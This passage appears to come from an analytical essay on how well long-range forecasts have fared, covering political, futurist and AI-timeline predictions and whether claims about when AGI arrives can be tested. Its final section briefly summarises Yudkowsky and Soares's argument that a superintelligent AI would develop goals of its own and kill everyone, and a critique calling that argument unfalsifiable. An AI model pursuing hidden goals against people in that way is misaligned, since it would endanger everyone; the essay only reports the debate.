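| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists clearly did better than the generalists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. The specialists also had a lower rate of false alarms. When they gave a change a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

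Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why countries break up.

Errors grew with the forecast horizon, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear status. Part of that growth is unrelated to skill, since more countries change over longer periods and the benchmark's error grows too. The nuclear specialists' error was about two-thirds lower than the benchmark's at ten years and half as large at 25. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower at ten years, but only about a tenth lower at 25. Tetlock and colleagues extended curves fitted to these errors and projected that the border forecasters would do no better than a constant forecast of 50% after just over fifty years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better after a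 hundred. The curves were fitted to only three horizons, so they are weak evidence about forecasts a century ahead.

The nuclear result depends on three countries: India and Pakistan, which both held tests in 1998, and North Korea, which first held one in 2006. Pakistan alone counts as a change five times, because its tests fall within several of the periods. The statistical analysis treats these as separate results, so the specialists' advantage is less certain than it looks. The study is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it can't show how common such things are, because Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects on which they thought forecasters had a fair chance.

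People tended to raise their probabilities too little as the forecast period grew longer. If an event is equally likely each year, a 10% chance within five years implies a 41% chance within 25, but most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for later dates than a constant rate implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. Someone who forecast AGI in the same way would give it too low a chance by 2100, given their forecast for 2031, unless they had a reason to expect the yearly rate to fall.

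In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. Specialists put the chance at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. Whether a single event happens is weak evidence of which group judged the risk better, and this also applies to the arrival of AGI. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same figures, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more skilled would hardly have changed the forecast.

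### Is AI harder to forecast than politics?

Forecasting AGI must in some ways be harder than forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons, so a specialist knew what building them required and could ask whether Pakistan had the equipment and the motive. Nobody has built AGI, and experts don't agree on what would be enough to build it. The political forecasters could also compare dozens of countries, and "no change" was the right answer for most of them.

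In other ways AI may be easier to forecast. A few leaders can start or abandon a weapons programme, and a coup can overturn decades of policy. Computing, by contrast, has become cheaper for decades under many different governments, and published discoveries remain available to other researchers. Kahn and Wiener thought that broad trends were easier to project than unique chains of events, and progress in AI involves both. If AGI mainly needs more computing power, forecasters can extend a trend, but if it needs a way of learning that nobody has thought of, they have to predict when someone will make a single discovery. The nuclear and border results don't help much with that.

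### Two verdicts on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky thinks that people who made long-range predictions about technology did a reasonable job, while the programmer Dan Luu thinks they did terribly. Karnofsky and Luu evaluated different forecasters and used different standards.

Critics of Karnofsky's claim that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. To answer them in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these science-fiction writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table covers the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

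| Writer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate if they count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky by predicting in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of his hardest dated predictions about technology, five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous. His hit rate is therefore 83% if the ambiguous predictions are left out and 50% if they count as misses. Karnofsky used the higher rates, which leave them out. Most of the predictions in the full set had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

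Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those Luu could score, 10%. Luu's figure for Kurzweil comes from the same list of predictions that Kurzweil's admirers often say was 86% correct. Karnofsky cites two other evaluations of Kurzweil that allowed for "weakly true" answers. True and false predictions were about equal in number for 2009, but false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019.

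Luu's grading of Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions in 2004, shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the grading standard. Yegge was right about 50% of the time when Luu graded the predictions as written, but scored between seven and eight out of nine with credit for getting the general direction right. However, Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead, and Luu included him because he remembered Yegge as accurate.

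A high hit rate can also mean that someone only makes safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu points out that Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims, so his method would not identify a big change until it was already very likely.

Strict marking is better for deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction. For the broader question of whether anyone can see thirty years ahead, Karnofsky usefully distinguishes being overconfident from having nothing worthwhile to say. If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their hundred predictions 90%, and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. If they had given each prediction 45%, the same list would have scored about 0.25. Their list may still have been better than what an ordinary engineer would have written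 in 1967, but nobody asked an engineer to write one for comparison. Karnofsky's "fine" is therefore hard to confirm, because he has to judge from hindsight how difficult the predictions were.

Luu is more persuasive about how forecasters go wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He said it was already rising by almost half a year per year, but by Luu's figures the rise was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which could not continue forever. A forecaster who extends a steep trend needs to know what is causing it. The people Luu found more accurate knew their fields in detail, but such knowledge did not always prevent mistakes. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, had excellent information and still said the iPhone had no chance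 of gaining significant market share.

### What the founders of AI promised

Critics of today's forecasters most often quote early predictions about AI, including those of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of the field, and the mathematician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these early predictions back to the original texts.

| Who and when | What they expected | By when |
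|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 |
| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

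All of these dates passed without the predicted event. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. Turing's date of about 2000 was later than most.

Some of the predictions were less extreme than their reputation. Simon expected people in 1980 to still have the advantage over machines in rough physical work and in jobs that depend on meeting others face to face, so his prediction fell short of high-level machine intelligence. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly gave Turing's first name as "Ronald".

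Good's 1959 forecast had two parts, which people seldom quote together. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within a hundred years, and he estimated that, if so, it would take 13 to 30 years. The range was wrong, but the forecast for the century runs until 2059 and is still open.

Not everyone in the field shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. The last group has been right so far. Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about programs that gave expert advice on narrow subjects, with few claims about human-level machines. At a meeting in 1984, AI researchers themselves warned of an "AI winter" if they promised too much.

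In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of human-level AI, reducing each to a single date. The dates varied widely, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had failed. Katja Grace later found that the apparent similarity between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so that finding should be disregarded.

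The collection was also a poor sample. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts, which contractors had compiled for MIRI, an AI safety research institute. About 70% of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors with more contacts in machine learning might have found forecasts with quite different dates.

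Predicting for decades that AGI is "about twenty years" away is not necessarily foolish. Someone who believes that AGI has a constant 3.5% chance of arriving each year should always give a median about twenty years ahead. They may be wrong, however, to keep the 3.5% estimate after many years without success.

### Dreyfus and the limits of being right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he expanded into a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. Researchers at the time mostly wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, or had it search through possible moves. Dreyfus thought these techniques would not produce human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's argument to be poor but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had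 gone.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages make clear, he meant a computer using the techniques of the day. The distinction mattered little for forecasts of 1980, since nobody had a better method ready, but it mattered a great deal for forecasts of the 2020s. Language models run on digital computers, but they learn from examples, and they translate and hold conversations far better than hand-written programs did. A reader whom Dreyfus convinced in 1965 should have thought human-level AI by 1980 very unlikely. To lower their estimate for 2065 nearly as much, they would also have needed an argument that every other method would fail.

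Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine, in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes modern neural networks fairly well, but Shannon could not say when such a machine would come. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs based on rules of thumb, and nothing spectacular in that time from imitating nerve cells.

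A critic could also be right about the near future for bad reasons. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem ruled out intelligent machines, an objection Turing had answered in 1950. Taube and Dreyfus would score equally well on whether human-level AI would arrive by 1980, so only their reasons show which of them was worth listening to. Even Dreyfus's best reasons were about a method that researchers later replaced.

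### Wider ranges for early and late dates

Every forecast that put AGI in a year before 2026 was too early. This doesn't prove that forecasters lean towards early dates, because a date that has passed without AGI can only have been too early, and a forecast made in 1970 for 2150 can't be judged yet. Someone who has already lowered the yearly chance of AGI because seventy years went by without it would be counting the same evidence twice if they lowered it again merely because Simon and Good expected AGI during those years. Those failed forecasts are a better reason to give less weight to confident dates from leading researchers, whether early or late.

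The best-supported fault in these records is overconfidence, which forecasters can correct by widening their ranges. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the true date only half the time is roughly as overconfident as Kahn and Wiener were. On a bell-shaped curve, a 90% range is about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range, so this forecaster would need to widen their ranges by that factor. The table applies this correction to two people who each allow for a factor of two either way in the waiting time. It widens their ranges on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same.

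| | Median in 20 years | Median in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range as first stated | 10 to 40 years | 50 to 200 years |
| 90% range after stretching | 4 to 108 years | 18 to 540 years |
| Chance within ten years, before and after | 5%, then 25% | Almost 0%, then 1% |
| Chance by 2100, before and after | 99.9%, then 90% | 24%, then 38% |

The amount of stretching is only illustrative, because it is based on a list of inventions rather than on dates for AGI. *Futurism's Track Record* also recommends broad ranges for the timing of innovations, and adds that forecasters should track research inputs as well as calendar time. Stretching lowers the first person's figure for 2100 and raises the second person's, while both must give more weight to the next ten years. Their medians stay eighty years apart, and the old forecasts give neither person a good reason to adopt the other's date.

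## How recent short-term doubts and promises turned out

Since 2022, forecasters have made many predictions about AI that are precise enough to score and whose dates have already passed. Each looks only a few years ahead, but these records avoid several faults of the older ones because many of the forecasters gave probabilities and someone later checked the outcomes.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast and argued in four stages, and the institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for persuading others.

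By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
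| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same kind of language model improved at all four tasks. The combined ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably nearer to three to one than to the roughly 65 to one that would follow if the results were independent. When events are linked in this way, a well-calibrated person who gives each of four events a 10% chance will occasionally see all four happen.

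Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

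Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

The participants did worse against two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so its overall success is no reason to expect AI to stop advancing. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's and may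 have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Nobody has a trend line for the distance left to AGI, so forecasters can't simply apply the trend rule to 2100.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also tested whether people who forecast the next few years well share a view of the distant future. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of several risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

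This means that neither sceptics who see little danger by 2100 nor experts who see a lot can claim that the most accurate forecasters agree with them. Skill at short-range forecasting may still be useful for long-range questions, because the test was too weak to detect anything but a strong connection between the two.

Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so someone could score well by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons while being badly wrong about language models. The scores also reflect a lot of luck. If lasting skill explained a tenth of the variation between participants, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.13 (0.4 times the square root of 0.1). With 169 people, the margin of error is about 0.15, so that result would be indistinguishable from zero.

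The long-range questions were also about catastrophe, and you can't necessarily tell from a person's view of the risk when they expect AGI. One person may expect AGI in 2035 and think it will be safe, while another expects it in 2080 and thinks it will be disastrous.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a later survey, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 for a website called AI Digest. It compares their accuracy with when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Half of them expected it by 2030. Those who expected it later forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant.

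Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline. Ege Erdil, for instance, could expect scores to rise quickly but think they are weak evidence of when machines will take over most work. The website found its forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, and 90% of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so the survey can't show how people with very long timelines would have done.

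### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks well. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88%, against an actual 80.9%), and too low for Cybench, a set of security exercises (62%, against an actual 82%).

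The survey's respondents did worse outside the benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. The survey was partly meant to test the view of the future behind that work, so the AI Futures Project has an interest in the result, although outsiders can easily check the revenue figures.

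In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of outcomes with the estimates in his March 2025 article and with forecasts that he and others made for the LEAP panel. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
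| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
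| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more confident in AI than the average panellist, but he expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest forecasters had expected for the end of 2025. So "almost everyone" is a slight exaggeration. He gives a sensible reason for his error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

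The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. An OpenAI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months. It is unclear from this rule whether their longer-range promises would arrive up to a year late or take up to three times as long. Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years would become at most four years in the first case and up to nine in the second.

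The leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author. It counted one success among five settled forecasts. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and marks late ones as wrong, while Todd gives credit for being nearly on time. Five forecasts are also far too few for a meaningful hit rate.

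Todd has a stake in his conclusion because people accused him of repeating company hype in his March 2025 article, which gave AGI a significant chance of arriving by 2030. But he does publish his misses, including two of his five formal forecasts that were much too slow. The other three were within his stated ranges. Like most forecasters, he also expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't.

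### The grading of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario makes many predictions with specific dates for the years before takeoff, the rapid climb from automated programming to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
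| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The project got 58–66% by averaging over categories, such as revenue or computing power. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The project chose to average over categories because it is less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much companies will have.

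One of the lowest scores was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a critic on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders says this is mainly because the project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The speed-up may have grown at a reasonable rate from a lower starting point. Another score depends on which forecast is used for comparison, because the curve the project originally published contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the project's central model.

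In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. Faster progress does not explain the whole rise, because the project had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. The clearest failed predictions were about people and governments. Public concern hardly moved in the survey the project used, and China did not merge its AI companies' work into a national effort by mid-2026. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. According to Todd, the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

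Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline resembled Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. As a forecast, it was moderately too fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, something due in two years takes two years and eight months. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, says he has always thought projections of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark". The scenario's predictions for 2025 and early 2026 were closer than that, but they cover only the period before AI research begins to speed itself up. The scenario places that change in 2027, and no score yet covers that part.

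The project chose the measures and graded its own predictions, and its reputation depends heavily on the scenario. It has published its spreadsheet, so a critic can regrade the predictions.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks made predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He has marked them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. For most, he gave a year before which something would not happen, and for others a year by which it would. He labelled a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. When a date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

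Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that he predicted fairly well but was "a little too optimistic". He had thought that from 2025 onwards laboratories might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, but he knows of no such demonstration. He had also expected that by 2025 talking assistants would keep track of a long relationship with their user, but he thinks language models still lack the memory for it.

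Brooks's best prediction about AI was that a widely accepted "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas researchers had already published. Language models became that thing in 2023, and the key paper dated from 2017. Brooks got the date right but admits he had no idea it would be language models.

A prediction that an event will happen "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it holds even if the event never happens. Brooks deserves more credit for the predictions that could have been wrong by being too early or too late. One was that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week at some point from 2022 to 2026. It failed when both companies offering such flights paused them.

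In the summer of 2026, Brooks settled seven predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), leaving 19 open, none dated before 2030. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's sister company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He is very probably right, even though he made the test harder for himself by counting taxis that people assist remotely.

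Brooks applies a stricter standard to another of his predictions, that no driverless taxi service will operate between any two points in part of a city before 2032. Waymo already offers something close to this, but Brooks leaves the prediction open because staff still advise the cars remotely when they get stuck. By the looser standard he used for the 50 cities, he would probably have to mark it as too pessimistic.

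Brooks founded several robotics companies, one of which has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots, and his current one makes wheeled warehouse robots. He knows from experience how hard it is for a robot to handle a cluttered house. He also competes for attention and money with the makers of humanoid robots, some of whose claims he calls delusional. His scorecard is good evidence that robots have improved slowly, but it includes few tests of the intellectual work that Todd and the tournament measured.

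### Do the underestimates justify earlier dates?

If forecasters keep underestimating progress, it seems reasonable to move their other forecasts earlier too. Besides the tournament and Todd's review, evidence for this habit comes from an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters there also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

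Deciding how far to move the dates is much harder. In December 2024, researchers expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it apparently took less than two. Moving their 2098 date for full automation of labour earlier by the same number of years gives about 2070, while shortening the wait by the same proportion gives 2029. No record of past errors shows which correction is right, and both are based on the researchers' most striking mistake. Full automation also requires robots that can nurse patients and mend roofs, and Brooks was too optimistic about robots.

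In mathematics, rising benchmark scores were a fair warning of progress on unsolved problems. Todd had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but by October 2026 OpenAI claimed that its systems had solved hundreds of open problems. This counts against the rival interpretation that forecasters misjudged the benchmarks but that the error hardly matters, because a high score is weak evidence of general ability.

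Evidence from programming is more mixed. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated that AI made them four times as fast on average. They may well be overestimating, since the developers in the first trial also felt faster than they were.

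The AI Futures Project turns such figures into a date by assuming that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median for the doubling time is five months, and he thinks the speed-up will be about 20 times when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. Getting there would take about 21 months from his estimate of two times, about 13 months from the Anthropic staff's figure of four, and about 38 months from 1.1, which is in the middle of METR's range. Even a very large disagreement about present usefulness therefore moves the date by only about two years, provided the gain keeps doubling every five months. That rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because the evidence for it comes largely from the same staff surveys.

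In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says the people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but he asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, and it grew faster than even most enthusiasts expected. But at $100 billion a year, it is less than a tenth of one per cent of world output, so any effect on growth would be hard to see. Most forecasters with early dates had not expected to see an effect yet, so its absence is only weak evidence for late dates over early ones.

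Suppose that someone who thinks present methods are enough for AGI would have forecast the benchmarks as the tournament's experts did, and someone who thinks a new method is necessary would have forecast them as the superforecasters did. The two groups' averages, 24.6% and 9.7%, then give a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which raises the probability that present methods are enough from 50% to 71%. In the two-route model, the chance of AGI then rises from 30% to 40% within five years and from 84% to 91% within 75 years. The AI Digest results suggest a ratio much closer to one, because people who expected AGI sooner forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. With a ratio near one, neither chance should change much.

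## Which timelines can be proved wrong, and when

The short-range records do little to show whether people who expect AGI early are more accurate than people who expect it late. AGI's arrival, or a long wait without it, will eventually show that some of them were wrong, but each claim about dates can be proved wrong only at certain times.

| Claim | What it rules out | When it could fail | When it could be proved right |
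|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | A world without AGI at the end of 2030 | Only at the end of 2030 | Any day until then |
| Not before 2060 | AGI in any year up to 2059 | Any day until 2060 | Only at the start of 2060 |
| Some time this century | A world without AGI at the end of 2100 | Only at the end of 2100 | Any day until then |
| Never | AGI in any year at all | Any day | At no time |

The cautious-sounding forecast that AGI will arrive "not before 2060" could be proved wrong next year, whereas "some time this century" can't be proved wrong until the century ends. The table is based on the assumption that people will agree on whether AGI has arrived, but they may not. More than a fifth of the AI authors in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought it already had.

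Most careful forecasters give probabilities, and one outcome can't prove a probability wrong unless that probability was 0 or 100%. Otherwise, the outcome can only be evidence for one forecaster over another.

### Fifty per cent against five per cent

Suppose Ana gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and Ben gives it 5%. An onlooker initially thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be the better one.

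If AGI arrives in time, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in Ana's favour, because she gave that outcome 50% and Ben gave it 5%. The onlooker's confidence in Ana rises from 50% to 91%. If AGI doesn't arrive in time, the ratio is only 1.9 to 1 in Ben's favour, because he gave that outcome 95% and Ana gave it 50%. The onlooker's confidence in Ana then falls to about 34%.

People who mock Ana in January 2031 will therefore be overreacting, since she always gave a one in two chance of no AGI. The test still doesn't favour her, because her expected loss of credibility equals her expected gain. The onlooker, who averages the two forecasts, gives AGI a 27.5% chance of arriving by the deadline, so Ana will probably lose a little credibility but may gain a lot.

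If Ana had said 90%, the absence of AGI would favour Ben by 9.5 to 1. Repeated failures also strengthen the evidence against her. If she renews her 50% for each following five-year period, Ben renews his 5%, and AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2045, the combined ratio is about 13 to 1 in Ben's favour.

The disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil will be harder to settle, because either outcome would be only modest evidence for one of them. Kokotajlo gives a little over 50%, and Erdil about 20%, to AIs overtaking every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion. If this happens, the evidence will favor Kokotajlo by about 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favor Erdil by about 1.6 to 1. An onlooker who starts with even odds should end up with roughly 71% confidence in Kokotajlo in the first case and 38% in the second.

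### Agreeing about the next decade

Clara and David both give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, at a constant rate of about 1% a year. Clara expects that rate to continue. David expects it to drop to a tenth of that in 2037, because he thinks growth in computing power will have stopped by then. As a result, Clara gives AGI a 54% chance of arriving by 2100, and David gives it 16%.

Clara and David give AGI the same chance of arriving by 2036, so the likelihood ratio between their forecasts is one whether or not it arrives by then. If they also expect the same benchmark scores, revenues and failures over those ten years, no result from the period can favour either forecast. After that, an arrival by 2060 would favour Clara's by about 9 to 1, while no arrival by 2060 would favour David's by only 1.3 to 1. Even a century that ends without AGI would favour David's by only 1.8 to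 1.

Until 2037, Clara and David can only examine each other's reasons. She could ask him how much past progress came from extra computing power, and he could ask her what would keep research moving without it. These questions are useful, but reasonable people can still disagree about the same history.

### Does being hard to test count against a forecast?

"AGI this century" is at least as probable as "AGI by 2030", but it takes seventy years longer to refute. Being hard to test therefore doesn't make a claim less likely to be true. However, forecasters who make such claims lack a track record, so other people have less reason to accept their confidence in place of an argument.

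Some claims are untestable in principle. If someone says that AGI will come eventually but gives no date, they can never be proved wrong. A sceptic may say that a machine could do everything people do and still not be "really" intelligent. If no behaviour could change the sceptic's mind, they are not forecasting behaviour.

Other claims are definite but can't be tested yet, which shouldn't count against them. I. J. Good's hundred-year forecast, made in 1959, can't fail until 2059, and Dwarkesh Patel's argument that the yearly chance of AGI "craters" is about the years after 2030.

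A forecast deserves suspicion when its defenders change its date or definitions to protect it. Ray Kurzweil's admirers do this when they grade his early dates leniently, and Rodney Brooks does it when he changes what counts as a driverless taxi from one prediction to the next.

Anyone can still score a published forecast after the forecaster revises it. The AI Futures Project, for example, has moved its dates later and then earlier again, but it published each version. A forecaster who gave 2027 a high probability in 2025 should still be judged on that forecast, even if they lowered the probability in 2026.

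Evidence can raise someone's confidence in a theory only if the opposite evidence would have lowered it. So anyone who says recent events have made them surer of an early or a late date should be able to name a result from the same years that would have made them less sure.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The best-known argument of this kind in AI is about danger, and people often apply it to timelines without noticing the difference. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training with anything like present methods will give a superintelligent AI strange goals of its own, and that it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

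Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They object that it makes no testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, though they don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a superintelligence that kills people as evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and Erdil is the forecaster who now disagrees with Kokotajlo about 2029.

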